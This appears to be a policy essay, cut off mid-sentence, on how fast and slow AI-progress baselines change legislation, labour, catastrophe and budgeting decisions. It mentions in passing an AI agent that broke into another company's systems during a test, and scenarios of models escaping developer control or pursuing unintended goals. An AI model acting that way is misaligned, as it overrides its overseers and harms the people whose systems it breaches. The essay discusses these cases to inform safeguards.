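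If superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, that would be only weak evidence against the people who thought it possible. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #194* that some will use it to discredit all of them. He compares this to the 2016 American election, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure that Hillary Clinton would win. Had Clinton won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. The same holds for Christiano, who gives superintelligence a one in three chance. Compare him with a sceptic who gives it a 2% chance over the same year. If nobody slows AI down and superintelligence does not arrive, the result favours the sceptic by 98 to 67, or about 1.5 to 1. If it does arrive, the result favours Christiano by about 17 to 1.

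Other observations would be more informative, and some will be available soon. Erdil, the best-known member of the slow side, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. If AI does both, the slow side's list of missing abilities will be shorter.

| Claim | Strongest evidence for it | Strongest evidence against it | Observation that would settle it |
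|---|---|---|---|
| AI's large effects will take decades | Earlier general-purpose technologies took that long, and companies still need engineers after AI took over most coding | AI companies can use AI in their own research at once, without waiting for wider adoption | Whether AI does half of knowledge work within a few years of being able to do most of it |
| AI can't transform the economy until it learns on the job | GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't replace Patel's video editor | AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic without this ability | Whether AI research becomes fully automated while AI still learns worse than a new employee does in six months |
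| Full automation needs many separate advances | AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others | Automated AI research could deliver many advances together | Whether the missing abilities arrive within months of each other or years apart |
| AI research will speed up as mathematics did | METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | The figure covers well-specified tasks, and large experiments are slow and expensive | Whether progress keeps accelerating at several companies without faster growth in computing power, on data that outsiders can check |
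| Committed investment will keep progress fast | Companies have already borrowed the money for new chips | Past progress relied on computing power growing more than fourfold a year, which can't last | Whether AI keeps improving at the same pace once that growth slows |
| Company leaders predict AI too early because they profit from it | Early dates help them to raise money | Their recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic | How their dated predictions compare, over many settled questions, with those of people who have no stake |
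| Continuing the measured trend is the neutral assumption | AI has improved exponentially for years, and METR has seen no sign of slowing | The trend differs enormously between tests and real work | Whether the length of real tasks that AI completes starts to grow as fast as the length of test tasks |
| Those who predict superintelligence soon must prove it | No earlier technology has done anything similar | Those who predict a slowdown also predict a change | None, because the answer depends on how costly each kind of mistake would be |

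## What each baseline changes in policy

A government that expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and one that expects it in 2040 could still agree on many policies. Both would want AI companies to report serious accidents, for example. They would disagree most about measures that take a long time to set up and measures meant to slow AI down.

### Laws that start too late

In November 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require companies that develop the strongest models to follow safety frameworks and report incidents, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) add in *The strongest AI bills yet* that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used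 them, even internally. CAISI, the federal office that evaluates AI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. But most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

Suppose the president signs it on 1 July 2027. Most measures would then start on 1 January 2029. The last column below gives the latest signing date that would give the evaluators a year to work before the milestone.

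| Superhuman AI researcher arrives | Most measures start | Latest signing date for a year's practice |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 year too late | Mid-2025 |
| End of 2030 | 2 years before | Mid-2028 |
| End of 2040 | 12 years before | Mid-2038 |

If the milestone comes in 2027, most of the act's measures will be too late, because they wouldn't start until June 2028 even if the president signed it today. If it comes in 2030, Congress has about a year and a half to finish the law. If it comes in 2040, Congress could run trials for years first.

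July 2027 may also be optimistic. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills got through committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he or his successor didn't sign the act until the end of 2028 or soon after, most measures would start in mid-2030. So the matter is nearly as urgent for an official who expects the milestone in 2030 as for one who expects it in 2027.

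AI also improves before a new law takes effect. In 18 months, the length of task it can handle grows about 23-fold if it doubles every four months, sixfold if it doubles every seven, and 2.4-fold if it doubles every 14. At the slowest rate, the evaluators would start with systems fairly similar to those Congress had in mind, but at the fastest, some of the tests Congress had discussed would probably be useless.

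The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary order a company to halt a dangerous model, but the Secretary would need evidence of danger. If the government's evaluators are among the measures that wait 18 months, that evidence would have to come from the companies, their auditors or an accident. The White House has told leading developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, three months after their chief executives signed a voluntary accord. Voluntary measures can start quickly, but a company can also abandon them.

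A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security would have to write the rules within 90 days. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its session ends in early January, which would make the rules due around April 2027, early enough even for a 2027 milestone. However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems. That breach began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. In the fast case, the most important models are the ones that companies use for their own research, which this bill leaves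 out. The broader bill includes them, but most of it would take effect too late.

Governments can act faster with powers they already have. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

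If the milestone is far away, the law may instead be out of date before anyone needs it. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the cost of training a system of a given ability halved every year, a system that cost $100 million to train in 2027 would cost about $12,000 in 2040. An official who expects slow progress can take longer to write a law, but has to provide for regular revision.

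### Growth and jobs

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours.

The scenarios are close to LEAP's and range from AI as a capable assistant to AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

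The economists' median forecasts for the United States were:

| | 2030, slow | 2030, rapid | 2050, slow | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Adults who have or want a job | 61.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of national output | 55% | 52% | 52% | 45% |
| Median household income | $83,046 | $87,000 | $91,864 | $100,000 |
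| AI's share of electricity use | 2.3% | 7.4% | 5% | 15% |

Under rapid progress, the economists expected GDP to grow 3.3% a year in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s, while AI specialists expected 5.3% in the late 2040s. The economists' overall forecast, which allows for all three scenarios, was 2.5% in both periods.

On these forecasts, the choice of baseline matters much more for electricity policy than for labour policy. Unemployment differs by only one percentage point between the baselines, so an official who believed the economists would need a somewhat larger unemployment fund for the fast case. AI's share of electricity in 2030 is more than three times as high under rapid progress, and power lines and generators take years to build.

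On the economists' forecasts, a treasury that relied on taxing wages would not run out of money under rapid progress, but it would miss most of the gain in output. Their growth forecasts put output in 2050 at $54.7 trillion with rapid progress, against $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. Workers would get 45% of the larger amount, or $24.6 trillion, and 50% of the smaller one, or $21.9 trillion. Total pay would therefore be 13% higher under rapid progress, even with fewer people working, while all other income would be 38% higher. These figures combine medians from separate questions, so they are only a rough guide.

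The economists were much less certain about the effects of rapid progress than their median forecasts suggest. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would have or want a job in 2050 under rapid progress. A pension system designed for the median forecast of 55% might fail if participation fell that low.

Karger and colleagues also found that the economists disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected different rates of AI progress. Most of the argument about jobs and growth would therefore continue even if everyone agreed on a baseline. The survey may understate how much pace matters, because it closed before most of the evidence for the 2026 acceleration appeared. Only about 3% of the invited experts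 completed it, though the researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region.

#### The policies economists favour

The survey described six policies. About 72% of economists supported a retraining program that would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years, and about 62% supported longer and more generous unemployment insurance. Only 37% supported a basic income of $1,000 a month. Only 14% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

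Respondents forecast each policy's effect on growth and labour force participation, both in their overall view and under rapid progress. In the economists' median forecasts, none of the six policies changed from helpful to harmful between the two cases. They expected retraining to raise participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points in their overall view and by one point under rapid progress, and basic income to lower it by two points in both.

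Retraining is therefore a good candidate for a policy that doesn't depend on the baseline, but it also takes time. Someone who starts a two-year course in 2027 finishes in 2029, and by then AI may be able to do the new job as well. Several economists warned that automation could overwhelm such programmes under rapid progress. Training people for care and service work would make sense either way, because the economists expected it to grow from 46% of the labour force to 52.5% by 2050 in their overall view and to 57% under rapid progress. Members of the public instead expected that share to shrink to 42% if progress was rapid.

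The survey didn't specify a scenario when it asked which policies people supported, so it can't show whether the economists would change their minds about basic income if they expected rapid progress.

### Catastrophes and cybercrime

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI. The question defined this as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period. The median expert's answers were:

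| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Ten percent of the world's population is roughly 800 million people. A 0.08% chance of losing that many works out to an average of 640,000 deaths, and a 1% chance to eight million. Either number would justify spending a lot on prevention, so the baseline affects the size of the budget much more than the decision to have one.

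The choice of baseline could reverse the priorities within a budget for catastrophic risks. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow and about 67% if it is rapid. An office that divides its money between AI and other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war, might put AI first only in the fast case.

Forecasts of such small probabilities are fragile, as the institute's 2023 results on extinction showed. They also don't measure what a government would gain by slowing AI down, because a world where progress turns out to be slow may differ in other ways. For instance, a war may have cut off the supply of chips. Karger and colleagues give the same warning about their employment forecasts.

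Cybercrime policy depends less on the baseline. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses more than double in both forecasts, so banks and police forces don't need to agree on the pace of AI progress before they improve their defences.

### A health department that assumed fast progress

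England's health department chose its baseline before testing its plans. It assumed AI would be highly capable and used only three of the five British scenarios, the ones in which progress continues or takes off.

The Government Office for Science describes other large differences between the three scenarios. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and international standards keep AI mostly secure. In "Transformation Economy", AI replaces people in most tasks, and much of the profit goes abroad. In "Take-Off", some systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and competition leads developers to neglect safety.

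An exercise of this kind assumes highly capable AI, so it can show what else a plan depends on. Suppose a hospital wants AI to read its scans. In Augmented Growth, radiologists would still check the results. In Transformation Economy, the hospital might have no radiologists left to check them, and might depend on a foreign supplier that could raise its prices. The plan could then fail even though the AI works well.

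The exercise left out "Slow Burn", the scenario with the least adoption and the greatest risk to staffing plans. A medical degree takes about five years. If the government cut medical school places in 2027 because it expected AI to do much of the work, the shortage would begin around 2032, and restoring the places then would bring no additional doctors until 2037.

The department also left out "Open Frontier", in which progress slows but criminals widely use freely available models. Hospitals would face many more attacks and would not have the most capable AI to help them. For some plans, this slow scenario is a harder test than the fast ones.

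Problems can also arise when departments choose different scenarios from the shared set. If the health department plans for highly capable AI while the finance ministry budgets for slow progress, the health department may cut staff because it expects technology that the finance ministry has not agreed to pay for.

### Resilience or a negotiated slowdown

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's large effects to take decades, base their policy proposals on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend early-warning systems, accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also want defenders, such as software developers, to use AI against attackers.

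"AI as Normal Technology" recommends competition between developers, openly released models and several regulators instead of one, while acknowledging that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, arguing that this would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on those few.

The AI Futures Project made nearly the opposite choice. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the agreement as a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement. The two countries then spend a cautious decade learning to make AI safe and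 spreading its power widely.

Plan A relies on each side being able to see what the other is doing. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the parties would let each other see all their AI research. If one side objected to something, they would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

The slowdown in Plan A would still be faster than anything the economists forecast. In Plan A, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, according to a footnote that a reader quotes below the AI Futures Project announcement. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans do paid work. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expected the American economy to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and 55% of adults to have or want a job in 2050. The word "slowdown" could mislead a labour minister, because Plan A would need far larger changes to welfare and taxes than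 the economists' fast case.

Plan A would also have drawbacks if progress turned out to be slow anyway. A reader at Astral Codex Ten objected that slowing AI would delay useful inventions and make the world "worse for no reason", while problems such as falling productivity growth continued. Another replied that ordinary competition could take power away from most people even without superintelligence. That is a reason to regulate AI even on a slow baseline, but a weaker reason for a treaty that limits research for a decade.

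Fast progress could also defeat Plan A. In the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant argued that researchers might discover how to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The participant wanted penalties for sharing such knowledge. Someone replying on behalf of the plan noted that the scenario includes efforts to slow the search for better algorithms, and warned that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Plan A also assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the group's forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, which would leave governments even less time to negotiate.

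#### Pacing within the United States

A country can also slow its own companies without a treaty. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit the growth of capabilities or the resources developers use to build models, such as computing power. Amodei proposed a narrower rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days.

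If AI helps little with research, a company loses little during that waiting period, so someone who expects slow progress could accept the rule as a precaution in case they are wrong. If AI makes research much faster, the company loses a lot by waiting, but evaluators get time to examine a model before it helps to build the next. Even so, 90 days might not be enough. If a model could greatly improve its successor within a few months, evaluators might need longer to detect a hidden fault.

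Amodei said that a six-week delay was already "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that applied to all of them would remove the worry about falling behind each other, but foreign competitors, which it wouldn't cover, would have time to catch up.

### What both camps could accept

Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures would also help the AI Futures Project's programme, though the two groups would use them for different purposes.

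| Measure | Use if AI spreads slowly | Use if AI research accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn which products cause harm and can correct them | Officials hear early about models that escape their developers' control |
| Outside access to companies' tests and research data | Independent researchers can check claims about safety and usefulness | Governments can see acceleration before it appears in public models |
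| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report unsafe products | Staff can report dangerous work that outsiders cannot see |
| Better cyber defence | Losses from cybercrime are rising anyway | Defenders have more time to repair systems before stronger models attack them |
| Technical experts in government | Departments can judge what they buy and regulate | Officials can act on a warning within days |

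The Centre for Future Generations, which wrote both fast and gradual scenarios, likewise calls for resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, information and public institutions. Some of these measures have support from both American parties. For instance, Lieu and a Republican colleague have introduced a package of AI bills that includes support for whistleblowers.

The camps would still disagree about the details. An incident-reporting rule written for the slow case might cover only products on the market. In the fast case, the rule would also have to cover models companies use internally, and the slow camp would give up little by accepting that extension. Research transparency is harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to disclose more about high-stakes systems, but Plan A would open nearly all AI research to inspection, and companies would lose most of their trade secrets.

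The camps disagree more sharply about open models. Those who expect slow progress see openly releasing strong models as a way to spread the benefits and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Those who expect fast progress worry that an open release can't be recalled if someone discovers that the model is dangerous. A government could let developers openly release models that test below some level of ability, but the camps would set that level very differently.

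Emergency powers to halt a model might be easier to agree on, because a government would not have to use them unless an emergency arose. But the slow camp could reasonably worry that officials would use them to protect favoured companies or block competition. A law could reduce that risk by defining the danger narrowly and letting a court promptly review each order.

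## Making plans that hold under both

Better cyber defence is worth having at any pace of progress, but other measures are useful mainly if AI advances quickly, or mainly if it doesn't. Officials have to decide how much to spend on each before they know how fast AI will advance. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord advises planning for a broad range of dates rather than adopting a short or long timeline.

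### Ord's broad timelines

Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. He therefore sees a 10% chance that it will arrive by about 2029 and a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2126.

One reason for the wide spread is that informed people have disagreed about timelines for years. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, though Ord thinks those people see things more clearly about half the time. They also come from many fields, so nobody can judge all their evidence alone. A contributor to *Do confident short timelines make sense?* said their median estimate for superintelligence was decades away after talking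 to some colleagues and less than ten years away after talking to others.

Individual forecasters also give wide ranges. Ord splits Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will match top human experts into American presidential terms. The chance is 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms combined. On this forecast, a planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would probably be wrong.

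Ord warns officials against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick any convenient date that some expert finds credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. It probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, and by then only crude emergency measures will be possible.

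He extended the volcano example in a July interview published by the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026). If the eruption could come within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it has no time to build defences. If the eruption could also be ten years away, the town should start building earthworks to divert the lava too.

Ord also recommends hedging, which means preparing more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety do so much of it that they may be betting on an early date. One reader of the Forethought essay disagreed, arguing that too few AI safety people work on slowing AI down, which would matter most if little time is left.

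Plans for a late arrival should depend as little as possible on who is in charge today. By 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own.

### Whether disagreement still justifies the spread

Ord wrote before METR assessed Anthropic. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier after that assessment. Even Ege Erdil, Ord's example of someone with a long timeline, now has a median of 2040.

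The disagreement has not ended, though. Mother Jones reported in November that even among people who worry about an AI takeover, most thought the extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, retreated from an earlier article that had largely endorsed METR's findings. METR measured how much AI helps with AI research, and its report contains no evidence about the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines mostly dispute that step, because it may require data from other fields that takes years to collect.

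Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, because METR did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of this computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

In July, Ord gave another reason to expect late dates. A superintelligent system fresh from a data center might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. He guesses that it could need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the work.

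Disagreement is a good reason for a broad forecast only if the people who disagree have seen the same evidence, still hold those views and have forecast about equally well. Several of the forecasts Ord cites no longer meet these conditions because they date from 2023, before the first reasoning models. Todd's scoring also gives planners some reason to put less weight on the groups that most underestimated recent progress. But nobody has yet observed what happens after AI takes over AI research, so the people who disagree about that step still have equally little evidence.

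A rough average shows what this does to the forecast. Ord gives transformative AI about 10% within three years. Erdil gives 10–20% to a software-only singularity over the next three years. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. With equal weights and the middle of each range, the average is

(10% + 15% + 50%) / 3 = 25%

The three forecasts are of different events, and the last covers little more than a year, so 25% is probably too low for three years. It is still well above Ord's own figure. But Ord and Erdil each give at least a 50% chance to dates after 2038, so the average gives those dates at least a third of the probability, even if Lifland and colleagues gave them none. The evidence since March therefore supports a much higher chance of early arrival than Ord gives, but it doesn't support a narrow forecast.

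### A project that takes five years

Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about the risks from AI. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time. If the book would then be worthless, its expected value is

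0.8 × its value if it comes out in time

so the risk takes away only a fifth. Compared with a quick project that is certain to finish in time, the book is the better choice if it would do at least 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much good.

Whether to write the book or do the quick project depends heavily on the forecast. One reader of the essay gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. If the book would be worthless after that, it has to do twice as much good as the quick project to be worth choosing. At an 80% chance, it has to do five times as much. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, and he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

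The 80% figure also applies only to a project that delivers all its value at once. A new research institute might instead become useful in 2031 and stay useful for years. On Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls from 80% in 2031 to 50% in 2038. If the institute's value is spread evenly over those seven years, it keeps about 65% of that value on average.

The same reader argued that most people should work on short timelines anyway. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, the near future is easier to plan for, and work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late. Ord agrees that the scarcity of such work can matter more than the risk of finishing late. If scarcity doubles the value of the quick project, the book has to be 2.5 times as good as the quick project would be without that increase. Ord thinks the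 main mistake would be for everyone to make the same bet, so he suggests that people specialise, with some preparing for next year and others for the 2040s.

### Prepare now, wait or prepare in stages

A government department usually can't follow one plan for advanced AI arriving in the 2020s and another for the 2040s, so it has to choose one for each programme. Suppose a labour ministry may need a system that can pay benefits to several times as many people as today, and progress counts as fast if AI can do most clerical work by the end of 2029. The ministry can build the system now, wait, or design it and choose suppliers now but build it only if signs of fast progress appear.

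The figures below are invented. They are costs in millions of pounds, including the harm to people whose payments arrive late.

| Choice | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 28, for a system that is out of date before anyone needs it | 48 (28 for the system, 20 for harm it can't prevent) |
| Prepare in stages | 10, for the design | 90 (10 for the design, 20 for a hurried build, 60 for harm) |
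| Wait | 0 | 180, nearly all of it harm |

If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected costs are:

- prepare now: 28 + 20p
- prepare in stages: 10 + 80p
- wait: 180p

Waiting is cheapest if p, the probability of fast progress, is below 10%, and building now is cheapest if p is above 30%. Between the two, the ministry should prepare in stages. At 25%, for instance, the expected costs are 33 for building now, 30 for stages and 45 for waiting. If p is above 30%, the ministry should build now even if it thinks fast progress is less likely than not. It doesn't need an exact probability, since every figure from 10% to 30% leads to the same choice.

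A false alarm wastes money and can also damage the ministry's credibility. If the ministry builds a huge system that stands idle, parliament may refuse its next request, even a better one. Suppose this loss of credibility is equivalent to a cost of 12 after a full build and 2 after the design alone. The expected costs become 40 + 8p for building now and 12 + 78p for stages. The ministry should then build now only if p is above 40%, and should wait if p is below about 12%. But a ministry that waits and is then overwhelmed loses credibility too. If that loss adds another 20, the lower threshold returns to about 10%.

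Ord expects this to happen to some forecasters in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. A reader of his essay thought the scenario should have used a later year for that reason. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. For public statements, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That wording lets an official give a reason to prepare without promising anything for 2030.

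Preparing in stages works only if the signs appear early enough. If they come too late for the hurried build to help much, the cost of stages under fast progress might be 170 instead of 90. With the other figures in the original table unchanged, stages would never be the cheapest choice. The ministry should then wait if p is below 17.5% and build now if p is higher, including at 25%.

### Newman's signs of slow and fast progress

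In January 2025, three months before ikerino asked about the slowest reasonable pace, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman published *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, which described "the slowest timeline I can make a good argument for" and a fast one, and listed signs that would distinguish them. Newman (2025) defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity.

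In the slow scenario, good training data runs short and larger models bring smaller gains. Reasoning models keep setting records, but only on self-contained problems with clear answers, which limits their effect on productivity. If AI makes half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Agents stay unreliable, and fixing them takes breakthroughs that come only every few years. AI only doubles the speed of the researchers looking for those breakthroughs. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some industries, but the world works much as it did before. Newman leaves out wars, other catastrophes and deliberate pauses.

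In the fast scenario, models learn from data that other models generate, AI runs most of the experiments at AI companies, and new techniques let it learn continuously and handle messy work. Even then, Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without unusual luck. If AGI were only a few years away, we should see major progress on many of the signs in 2025, and on more or less all of them in 2026.

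| Sign of fast progress | Present by December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving on very hard tests | Yes | The best FrontierMath score has reached 94%, and AI has solved famous open problems. |
| The same training works for tasks without clear answers | Partly | Models are better at designing tests of AI than a year ago, but thezvi calls them "remarkably bad" at writing. |
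| AI handles work that doesn't fit into a tidy chat session | Partly | OpenAI's agents complete 58% of analysis tasks but have trouble planning experiments. |
| AI rarely makes silly mistakes and resists trickery | No | In July Ord expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation. |
| People widely use agents | Partly | Programmers rely on them, and their use for buying and selling is growing fast. |
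| People give AI longer and longer real tasks | Partly | Naam finds 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI. |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters | Partly | Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but gains in productivity are still doubtful. |
| A larger model brings broad improvement, preferably by the end of 2025 | Yes, but late | OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. |
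| Spending on data centers keeps multiplying | Yes | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending from 2023 to 2025, and AI companies are still borrowing heavily. |
| A major breakthrough arrives every year, ideally including continuous learning | Partly | Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but models still don't learn on the job as people do. |
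| AI speeds up AI research | Yes, at one company | METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. |

Four signs have appeared, six have appeared in part and one has not. That falls short of "more or less all", so by Newman's own test AGI is probably not imminent. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* adds that AI still struggles to run a business, which is the kind of messy work it would have to master in the fast scenario.

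The slow scenario has also been badly wrong. It predicted that AI would have particular difficulty with problems that take people more than a few hours, and AI has since solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations. Its central claim, that the gains would be limited to neat problems with clear answers, still fits much of the evidence. But the fast scenario includes a similar phase, which Newman described as an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and code but can't yet set research agendas. December 2026 looks a lot like that period, and would look much the same if AI progress were to stall there.

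The best way to tell the two scenarios apart is to measure how much AI speeds up researchers, because the slow scenario allows at most a doubling. The earlier estimates put OpenAI's researchers within that limit, at about 1.7 times, and Anthropic's beyond it, at more than 2.4. Readers of the LessWrong version, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, debated the same question in the comments. One gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would help an AI company's researchers as much as working ten times faster. Another expected a doubling at most, because computing power and judgement would hold researchers back. With a month to go, the second forecast is closer.

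### Revising a baseline

People who decide what a sign means only after seeing it tend to be swayed by current opinion. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, opinion swung towards short timelines in early 2025, back towards long ones later that year, and towards short ones again in early 2026, while AI "gradually but relentlessly" became more useful every month. A planner can avoid some of this swinging by writing down in advance which signs to check, when to check them and what each result would mean. *towards better milestones for monitoring ai capabilities* recommends using specific abilities that AI is expected to gain on the way to AGI, to give early warning.

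The labour ministry might choose these for the summer of 2027:

| Sign | Result that points to fast progress | Result that points to slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI | An hour or more | Less than 25 minutes |
| AI's share of the work at AI companies | AI can do all or nearly all AI research | People still choose the experiments |
| Learning on the job | A model keeps getting better at an unfamiliar office job for weeks | A model loses what it learned when a session ends |

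The limits in the first row come from paces used earlier. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, eight months of growth gives 64 minutes if the length doubles every four months, and about 24 if it doubles every 14 months. The second sign is close to a test in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Under that test, Anthropic's prediction is clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research or do the other work the prediction implies. Outsiders may have to wait longer for an answer if companies don't release their best models.

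Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. It multiplies the old odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if progress is fast than if it is slow. Suppose that in October 2026 the ministry gave fast progress a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. In November it heard of the 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, to which even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. As an illustration, take 4% as the probability of that speed-up if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow. Then

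new odds = 1/4 × (4% / 1%) = 1

which is a probability of 50%. The speed-up was unlikely in both cases, but it is strong evidence because it was four times as likely in one of them.

However, the ministry has seen only a report of the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. If there was a 5% chance that the report would give this figure even when the true speed-up was smaller, the probability of such a report is 4% + 0.05 × 96%, or 8.8%, if progress is fast, and 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 6%, if it is slow. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 4 to about 1.5, so the ministry's estimate rises only to 27%. The ministry should build the benefits system now if its estimate is 50%, but it should still prepare in stages at 27%. A planner who starts from the 25% average above should skip this update, because Lifland and colleagues' forecast already accounts for METR's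 report.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled thinking there were good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by then. GPT-5 managed about two and a quarter hours at that success rate, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In 2026 Redwood Research revised its view in the other direction after finding AI more useful than expected. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, and now aims to review them regularly.

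Tadepalli suspects that many people now revise in only one direction. A simple check can catch this. Suppose the ministry is at 20%, gives a sign a 25% chance of appearing, and would move to 44% if it did. It then has to fall to 12% if the sign doesn't appear, because

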